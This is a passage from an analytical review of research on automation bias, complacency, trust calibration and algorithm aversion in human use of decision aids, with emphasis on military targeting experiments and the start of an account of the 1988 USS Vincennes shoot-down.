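Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise two older reviews of the conditions that influence automation bias, mostly with computer aids that predate modern AI. In one of these reviews, Goddard and colleagues (2012) identified a general disposition to trust as the most important influence. They also found that workload, time pressure and difficult tasks increase reliance on the machine, while experience and confidence in one's own decision reduce it.

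In 2017 David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that automation bias occurs even when a doctor's only task is to read a scan or an electrocardiogram, contrary to the common assumption that it appears only when people are juggling several tasks. They argued that the mental effort needed to verify the machine's output matters more than multitasking. The harder the output is to check, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't.

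Targeting software might give an officer two labels. The officer can check the first, "missile launcher", in ten seconds by opening a photograph. Checking the second, "weapons store", means going through three weeks of video and a file of intercepted calls. Lyell and Coiera's finding implies that the officer is more likely to accept the second label without checking it. The software is also more likely to get that label wrong, because a building's purpose isn't visible from above.

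People are more biased when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis, a finding that Jovchevski and colleagues attribute to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which brought together research on automation bias and complacency. The pooled experiments on the degree of automation also showed larger losses once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

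### Newer AI

Skitka's group replicated the basic result several times with students and pilots, and other researchers have since found it in medicine and with newer software. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the experiments were about healthcare and five were about national security.

In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Highly experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The gap overstates the harm of wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably raised the radiologists' accuracy above what they would have achieved alone. Even so, a wrong suggestion should not make a specialist who can see the whole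 image do so much worse.

Romeo and Conti conclude that professional expertise is the best protection against automation bias, though experts are far from immune. This seems to conflict with the 1998 result on experienced pilots, but the two kinds of experience may differ. A radiologist with twenty years in the job has mostly practised reading images, while a pilot with twenty years on automated aircraft has also learned to expect the autopilot to be right.

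Many of the 35 experiments measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong advice, a looser test than the 1999 experiment used. A junior doctor who can't read an electrocardiogram well and accepts the computer's wrong diagnosis may be making a reasonable choice with poor information. Romeo and Conti also use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so their conclusions are better evidence about relying too much on AI in general than about any one mechanism.

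Three of the studies found no automation bias. In a Dutch experiment on whether to renew teachers' contracts, people tended to follow the algorithm when its advice matched a stereotype, and were harder on teachers with Moroccan-sounding names. Studies of 124 police officers and of mental health diagnosis also found that people accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain the radiologists who relied on advice they rated poorly. Automation bias and selective agreement probably both occur. Selective agreement would still be a problem in a headquarters, since an officer who expects to find the enemy in a building would accept a label that confirms it and question one that doesn't.

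The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size depends on the task, the interface and accountability. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Of these two factors, effort is easier for a designer to change.

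Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both their text and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested. An AI summary is also harder to check than the aid in the 1999 study, where students had accurate gauges next to the aid's messages. If a summary of forty intelligence reports leaves out the one that mentions children, the officer reading it can find that report only by going back to the originals, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

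## Complacency, overtrust and reasonable reliance

An officer who accepts a machine's summary of forty reports without opening the originals has skipped a check. But nobody can check everything a machine does, and an operator who tried would be better off without it. Whether relying on a machine is a mistake therefore depends on how good the machine is, how long a check takes and how much harm an error would do.

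### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described people's dealings with automation in four terms, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions, including omission and commission errors. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little.

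Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a job without proper regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator whatever tasks remain. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about factories. Abuse can also cause misuse and disuse. If a headquarters sends an officer 300 flagged objects a shift, with no time to examine them, the officer will probably either approve them without checking or start ignoring them. Investigators who look only at the officer's conduct will miss the cause, which is the workload the headquarters set.

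Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes real cases of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which someone expects a person or machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour that trust makes more likely, but an operator may trust an aid and still not use it because switching it on takes too long.

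Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that military aviators' ratings of their trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. Seventeen active-duty aviators performed a set of simulated flying tasks, four of which had automation available with a reliability of 70% or 90%. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but an armed force shouldn't assume that a trust questionnaire will identify the operators who rely on a system too much.

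Lee and See identify three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Suppose software finds missile launchers in aerial photographs. Its performance is its record, such as 200 correct labels out of the last 205. Process is how it works, and an officer who knows that it matches outlines will expect errors when a launcher is under a tarpaulin. Purpose is what its designers built it for. If that was open desert, an officer has reason to doubt it when the unit moves to a city, even before it makes a mistake there. Trust that rests on only one of these bases tends to be fragile. Operators mostly see performance, which doesn't show how the software will do in new conditions.

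Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. But trust can be correct on average and still be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose the launcher software classifies 95% of objects correctly by day and 65% at night, and half the objects appear at night. An officer who always expects 80% accuracy is right on average, but trusts the software too little by day and too much at night.

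Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that trust changes much less than capability does. They also want trust to be specific. It should differ between functions, since a battery might track aircraft almost perfectly but identify them badly, and it should change promptly with conditions, for example when an enemy starts jamming the radar.

### The standard experiment on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

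After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

So the failures were not hard to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks and the machine had behaved consistently. An air-defence operator who also has to answer the radio is usually in this position.

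A related experiment by the same three researchers counts against treating complacency as a character flaw. They used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, which they called complacency potential. Lee and See report that people who scored high on it detected 53.4% of the failures of constant automation, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine does, though they say this needs more research. An army that chose suspicious people as operators might therefore not detect more automation failures.

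### How often should an operator check?

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several tasks can look at only one at a time. If one machine hardly ever fails, the best plan may be to look at it rarely, and an operator who follows that plan will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*) that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the real fault may be poor design.

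On this view, a researcher who calls someone complacent has to say how much checking would have been enough. Suppose software mislabels one object in 1,000, and a thorough check takes five minutes. Checking every label then takes about 83 hours for each error found. If the label only decides which photograph an analyst opens next, that is a waste of time, and an officer who skips the check is being sensible. If it decides which building an aircraft bombs, the check is well worth the time, and an officer who skips it is complacent.

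*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a model to calculate the most efficient way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention when one task is automated, and compares this with earlier experimental data. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's best strategy is also the same however reliable the automation is, so in that task past reliability was no reason to check the automation less often.

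Moray seems right about what the 1993 experiment can prove. The people with variable automation showed that it was possible to catch more failures, but whether the others should have done so depends on how much the extra failures mattered compared with the tracking and fuel tasks. With weapons, it is easier to decide how much operators should check, because a check may take seconds or minutes and a missed error can kill hundreds of people.

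### Ten hostile tracks in a thousand

How far to trust a single alarm depends on how rare the thing it detects is. Suppose an air-defence system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. A decision aid flags 95% of the hostile tracks and, by mistake, 2% of the other 990. On average, the results are as follows:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
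| Not flagged | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The aid classifies about 980 of 1,000 tracks correctly, or 98%. But it flags about 29 tracks as hostile, and only 9 or 10 of them are, so a flagged track has about a 32% chance of being hostile. An operator who hears "98% accurate" and fires at every flagged track will be wrong about two times in three.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because nearly all the tracks are harmless, and most of those are easy to classify. A broken aid that never flagged anything would classify 990 tracks correctly, or 99%, and would score higher than the working one.

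The reliability of a flag also depends on how many tracks are hostile, even if the software stays the same. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, as might happen during a mass attack, the same aid gives 95 correct flags and 18 false ones, so a flag is right 84% of the time. A crew that learned to trust the flags during such an attack would trust them far too much in a quieter period.

Now add a reviewer who examines each flag before the battery fires:

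| What the reviewer does | Wrongful engagements | Hostile tracks engaged | Hostile tracks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 19.8 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects half the false flags and no true ones | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects half the false flags and a fifth of the true ones | 9.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Rejects half of both | 9.9 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

A reviewer who rejects half the false flags and none of the correct ones prevents about ten wrongful engagements, but slightly more than half of the remaining engagements are still wrongful.

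Real reviewers also reject some true flags. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of them lets 1.9 more attackers through while preventing the 9.9 wrongful engagements. Review is still worthwhile unless letting one attacker through is more than about five times as bad as wrongly firing on one track. It might well be that much worse for a ship facing a missile that could kill the whole crew.

The last reviewer's decisions are no better than a coin toss. This reviewer rejects many flags, which a commander could mistake for independent judgement, but the share of correct engagements stays at 32%. The number of rejections therefore shows very little about a reviewer unless someone also records which rejections were right.

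People find it hard to work out how likely an alarm is to be correct. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, both for bags with a threat and for bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm is correct only 16% of the time. People tend to confuse this figure with the 95% chance that a bag with a threat sets off the alarm. They also neglect how rare threats are, and often they haven't been told.

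Du and colleagues tested which accuracy figures help people rely appropriately on an automated detector. Sixty people flew simulated drones while an imperfect detector warned of threats in the drones' photographs. Those who knew how often its alerts and silences were correct relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who knew what share of threats and non-threats it identified correctly. Knowing its overall accuracy also worked better than knowing those shares, probably because people can act on it without further calculation. But overall accuracy can be badly misleading when targets are rare, as the 98% in the air-defence example shows.

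### Why false alarms breed disuse

Designers usually make alarms sensitive because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), distinguish compliance, which is depending on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which in their narrower sense is depending on it when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and misses reduce reliance.

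The air-defence aid's silence deserves much more trust than its flags. The aid is correct for 970.2 of the 970.7 tracks it doesn't flag, while a third of its flags are correct. An operator therefore can't give a good single answer to the question "Do you trust the system?"

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They add that whoever set the alarm's threshold often did not consider how rare the event was. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of collision warnings may be false. In the air-defence example, the aid would have to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless tracks for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. Better sensors might achieve that, but Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that practical constraints make perfect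 detection difficult.

Some false alarms are worth having, though, if they mean fewer missed conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. They had an alert that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms among 80 aircraft. In the other it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking.

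However, more than half of the aircraft in that study were on course to come too close. Even the second alert was right 42 times out of 58 (72%), so it still deserved a quick response. But an operator who tires of flags that are right 32% of the time, and ignores half of them without looking, is doing the same as the coin-tossing reviewer in the table.

### Algorithm aversion

Ignoring a nearly worthless alarm can be reasonable, but rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement is a failure known as algorithm aversion, the opposite of overtrust. In the earlier example, the software correctly identifies 95 of every 100 tracks and the officer identifies 80. If the officer overrules the software whenever they disagree, the unit makes 20 errors per 100 tracks instead of the 5 it would make by following the software.

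McCarley notes in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Wickens and Colcombe summarise earlier experiments in which people with a highly reliable aid did better than people alone, but worse than if they had always followed the aid. When an aid's reliability fell below about 75%, however, people sometimes kept depending on it although they would have done better to ignore it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe operators as often making both errors, relying on aids too little and too much. Both may have the same cause. If a person's trust varies less than the aids' capability, which Lee and See call poor resolution, that person will trust good aids too little and bad ones too much.

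People may also be averse to algorithms because errors are easier to remember than successes. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others, described by Du and colleagues, people searched 200 pictures for a camouflaged soldier with help from an aid. Those who were later told how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who were not, which suggests that the second group had overestimated its errors. The same thing happened when the aid was a person, so some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may be a dislike of fallible advice from anyone.

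Aversion is also hard to recognise from outside. An officer who rejects an automated flag may be stubborn, or may have heard on the radio that a friendly aircraft was coming back with a broken transponder. Telling these cases apart requires a record of whether the officer or the system was right, which an army never gets for many targets.

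## Experiments with machine advice on targets and plans

Most of the evidence on automation bias and trust comes from cockpits, clinics and student laboratories. In a smaller group of experiments, people decided what to attack while a machine advised them. The results look contradictory, but the studies differ in whether people could check the advice and in what the researchers counted as following it. In one study, people reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, officer cadets seemed to ignore a computer's labels.

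### Early work with imperfect aids

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published a study of a simulated command post. Eighteen people chose an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it with, helped by one of four versions of a computer aid. The simplest version only listed information about the units, such as the distances between them. The other three recommended pairings, from a full ranked list to a single best choice. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

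When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did without it. When the 80%-reliable aid was wrong, people made worse choices if it had recommended a pairing than if it had only supplied information. When the 60%-reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of help did harm. People who get only information still have to work out the pairing, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake, but this helps little if the information is often bad. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to let operators inspect the raw data.

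Eighteen people is a small sample, but the results of the pooled experiments on the degree of automation are in the same direction. A form with the target, weapon and unit already filled in is equivalent to the single best choice offered in Rovira's experiment.

Other early experiments dealt with combat identification, the task of telling friend from enemy. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three studies in 2003 in which students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and said whether a soldier was hiding there. The students trusted the automated aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust wasn't warranted. An explanation can therefore make people more willing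 to accept a machine's errors without helping them judge how good the machine is.

In a 2009 experiment, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people decide whether to shoot, sometimes unaided and sometimes with identification aids of differing reliability. The aids imitated an infantry version of the transponder query that air-defence batteries use. The device reports a friend if it gets a reply and shows "unknown" if it doesn't. The researchers gave half the participants a number for each aid's reliability. This group adjusted their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability better than the others, who had to work it out for themselves.

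The lesson is the same as in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, where people used a detector better if they knew how often its alerts were correct. An army can give its soldiers such a figure only if somebody has measured it in similar conditions, and a figure from a training range may be wrong in a city.

### A curve across nine countries

In the largest experiment by far, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), about 9,000 adults looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. Roughly 1,000 participants came from each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

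Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten harder rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After they answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

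People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people in between, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, beginners trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

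The curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a person who corrected a mistake counts the same as one who gave up the right answer. It therefore shows how willing people were to change their minds, but switching is automation bias only if they should have kept their first answer.

In the practice rounds, with the whole aircraft in view and no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aeroplanes out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Many of them therefore had good reason to change their answers on the advice of an adviser supposedly trained for the task. They did take some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time on AI advice, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time.

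The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. The average score for AI background was 0.23, and the highest was 0.86. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly, so the 16% is an estimate for a kind of person who was rare in the survey.

An appendix to the paper bears more directly on judgement because it separates switches that corrected an error from switches that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People with more background in AI seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, though they may just have been better at the picture puzzle.

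### West Point cadets and young civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the aeroplane experiment with future army officers. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 236 completed the experiment in return for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

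There were reasons to expect either result. Officers who train for fast-moving battles might be readier to hand decisions to a machine. But West Point also teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions that can kill people, which might make them more careful. The cadets came out as more careful:

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
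| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The count includes only trials with an AI adviser in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The advice was correct in about half of these trials, so people could not make the error of following wrong advice in that half. The error rate across all the counted trials is therefore about half the rate in trials where the advice was wrong.

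The third row of the table corrects for this. It covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. The relevant figure for an army that wants to know what happens when its software is wrong is 8%, not 4%. By either figure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, do not overlap.

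The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections out of some 258 would mean that they turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aeroplanes correctly, so they can't have disagreed with correct advice nearly that often.

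The count more likely includes everyone who did not switch, even people whose answer was already right and matched the AI's advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44% of all rounds. That implies roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number counted, so the researchers do not seem to have excluded trials where person and machine agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The similar figures of 44% and 45% are therefore very weak evidence about whether either group was averse to algorithms.

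The paper is also inconsistent about how often people switched overall. Its summary tables put the rate at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The cadets switched less often in both sets of figures, so that comparison holds, but neither set is reliable enough to quote as the overall rate.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their education and training, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The young civilians switched about equally often in both cases. A sensible officer would give more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets did, although the description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment.

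But the two groups differ in more than training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had used chatbots and seen them produce confident-sounding falsehoods. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aeroplane requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person has not learned much about AI since 2022. Even so, people may have become warier of computer advice. The cadets were also at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. A survey of ordinary American students in 2025 would have removed most of these doubts.

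One result counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. After the model adjusted for group, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. However, the model tested only for a linear relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Skill at the task could also explain the difference between the groups, since the civilians got only 52% of the practice aeroplanes right. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

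The experiment could detect only commission errors. Without advice, people could not change their first answer, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone would miss a problem because the machine gave no advice. Students and pilots made many such omission errors in the founding studies of automation bias, and the cadets might have made them too.

### Advice that people could not check

People switched their answers in a minority of cases in the aeroplane experiments, but in most cases in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in the 2024 study imagined that they were directing drone strikes. They saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, some with a symbol for enemies and some with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.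 After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

The robot agreed half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of the truth. The first experiment had 135 participants, who faced either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. The second had 423 participants online.

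| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, making the robot more humanlike had little effect on how often people changed their minds. They reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in text.

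Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They thought people might have worked out that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty, but that is a lot to expect. A robot exactly as good as the participants in the first experiment, right 72% of the time and making its mistakes independently of theirs, would still have disagreed with them in about 40% of cases, or roughly 5 times in 12 trials. The random robot disagreed about 6 times in 12. With no feedback on who was right, participants could not have told the two robots apart.

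When two equally good judges disagree, either is as likely to be right, so reversing half the time would be reasonable. Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was better than they were, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong, but they had no way to learn this during the experiment. They were also selective about when they reversed their decisions. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start, and participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified civilians.

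The symbol had also disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check the advice only against their memory. Automation bias, in the strict sense Jovchevski and colleagues use, requires contrary evidence to be available. Holbrook and colleagues found something closer to deference under uncertainty. This is still a serious problem for an army, because an officer who can't see why software has labelled a building a weapons store is in much the same position as the participants. But the researchers say they did not mean to model real targeting, and their reversal rates should not be read as estimates of what a drone crew would do.

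### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in the Australian Army's research journal) describes a task where the evidence stayed on the screen. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner 500 metres away, using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each clip showed somebody, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a camera or phone. The cadets could shoot, by clicking a mouse, only after positively identifying hostile intent.

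Some clips had boxes and labels like those from image-recognition software, and the rest had none. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly.

In the first of the two scenarios, the cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the person carried. If the researchers used the standard logit model for such choices, their estimates imply that with clear video, cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they mostly shot the person with the camera. A correct label did not help, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

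Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets preferred to rely on their own eyes rather than the software. They also note that they had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and that this may have led some to ignore the labels. If the warning was the reason, an armed force that gives one can cancel the benefit of correct labels as well as the harm of wrong ones.

The labels also only named objects and did not recommend shooting, so they were more like Rovira's simplest aid, which supplied information, than like her aid that gave a single best choice. With 81 people, the estimates are imprecise, so the study may have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The result is a counterexample to the belief that people always follow a machine, but it doesn't show that soldiers are immune to machine advice.

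Comparing this study with the robot experiment suggests that people defer more when they can't see the evidence for themselves, as Lyell and Coiera's work on how hard advice is to verify would predict. But the two studies also differ in their participants, their warnings and nearly everything else, so confirming this would take an experiment that varied only the access to evidence.

### Senior officers' stated trust

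In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers who are much closer than cadets to running a headquarters. In October 2023 he questioned students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55 with long careers. Each read nine short descriptions of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. The officers rated their trust in each one from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

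Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology, 0.62 for the next level and 0.59 for the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. They also preferred systems that left people some control. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

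The survey shows that officers distinguish between systems when they answer a questionnaire. But the respondents knew how precise the technology was and how the operation turned out, which an officer looking at a new recommendation doesn't know. The survey also measured attitudes, which may not predict how carefully officers check recommendations at a console. In the simulator study by Ranes and colleagues, military aviators' trust ratings did not predict their use of the automation.

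*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary, reported that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent. The war-college averages are above the middle of the scale, so "lukewarm" might describe these officers better than "trusting" or "sceptical". The survey's title refers to decisions in the war room, but the survey described technologies for tasks such as strikes and protection, so it provides little evidence about how a general would treat a plan written by a machine.

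### Crews, stakes and shifts

None of these experiments tested how an experienced targeting or air-defence crew responds to wrong advice. The participants closest in skill were probably the twelve professional pilots in Hancock's simulator, who had to identify a target, select a weapon and release it, but that study examined how automating the attack affected the pilots' other tasks. Experience could make a crew better or worse at catching wrong advice, because a veteran of a targeting cell may have practised both reading the evidence and relying on the software.

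The experiments also lacked real stakes. A cadet who clicked on a man with a camera lost nothing, and a West Point cadet earned the same credit for careless answers as for careful ones. Fear of killing civilians might make a real operator check more, while fear of letting a missile through might make the same operator fire sooner. Researchers cannot settle this by giving crews false advice about real targets, so they need to learn what they can from exercises and records of actual engagements.

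These experiments did not test people over long shifts, though researchers could do so. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the robot experiments gave each person 12 decisions. In the classic complacency experiment, people became poor at catching the failures of a machine with constant reliability after about 20 minutes, which is longer than most cadets spent on the whole survey. The advice in the aeroplane and robot experiments was also wrong about half the time, so nobody could get used to a machine that was nearly always right. A targeting officer may approve hundreds of correct labels before the first wrong one appears, perhaps ten hours into a night shift. The cadets' 8% is not a basis for estimating how often such an officer would catch the error.

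## Two kinds of shoot-down: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Real engagements have the stakes that experiments lack, but armed forces rarely publish enough detail to show who knew what. Two sets of mistaken shoot-downs are exceptions. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, even though the ship's computers had correctly measured that the aircraft was climbing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews acted on their computers' mistaken classification of two friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew.

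### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The best account of the Vincennes shoot-down is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the crew's testimony and the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which recorded the radar's measurements and most operators' button presses second by second.

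On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 9:43 by the ship's clock. The fight was still going on at 9:47, when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its normal route led towards the ship. At 9:50 the cruiser's forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center, the room where the crew worked at their screens.

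The table compares the tapes with what the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 feet, over the runway | Several people recall hearing that fighters had taken off |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | An operator announces a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
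| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching and that it will fire at 20 miles |
| 9:52 | 22 | 9,200 feet | Some operators recall a descent beginning soon afterwards |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Two operators recall about 7,700 or 7,800 feet |
| 9:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Operators recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet, and one recalls 445 knots |

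Captain Will Rogers held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile point. He turned the firing key at 9:54:05, about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The first mistake concerned the transponder. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 transmitted the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, and Aegis recorded no other code from it.

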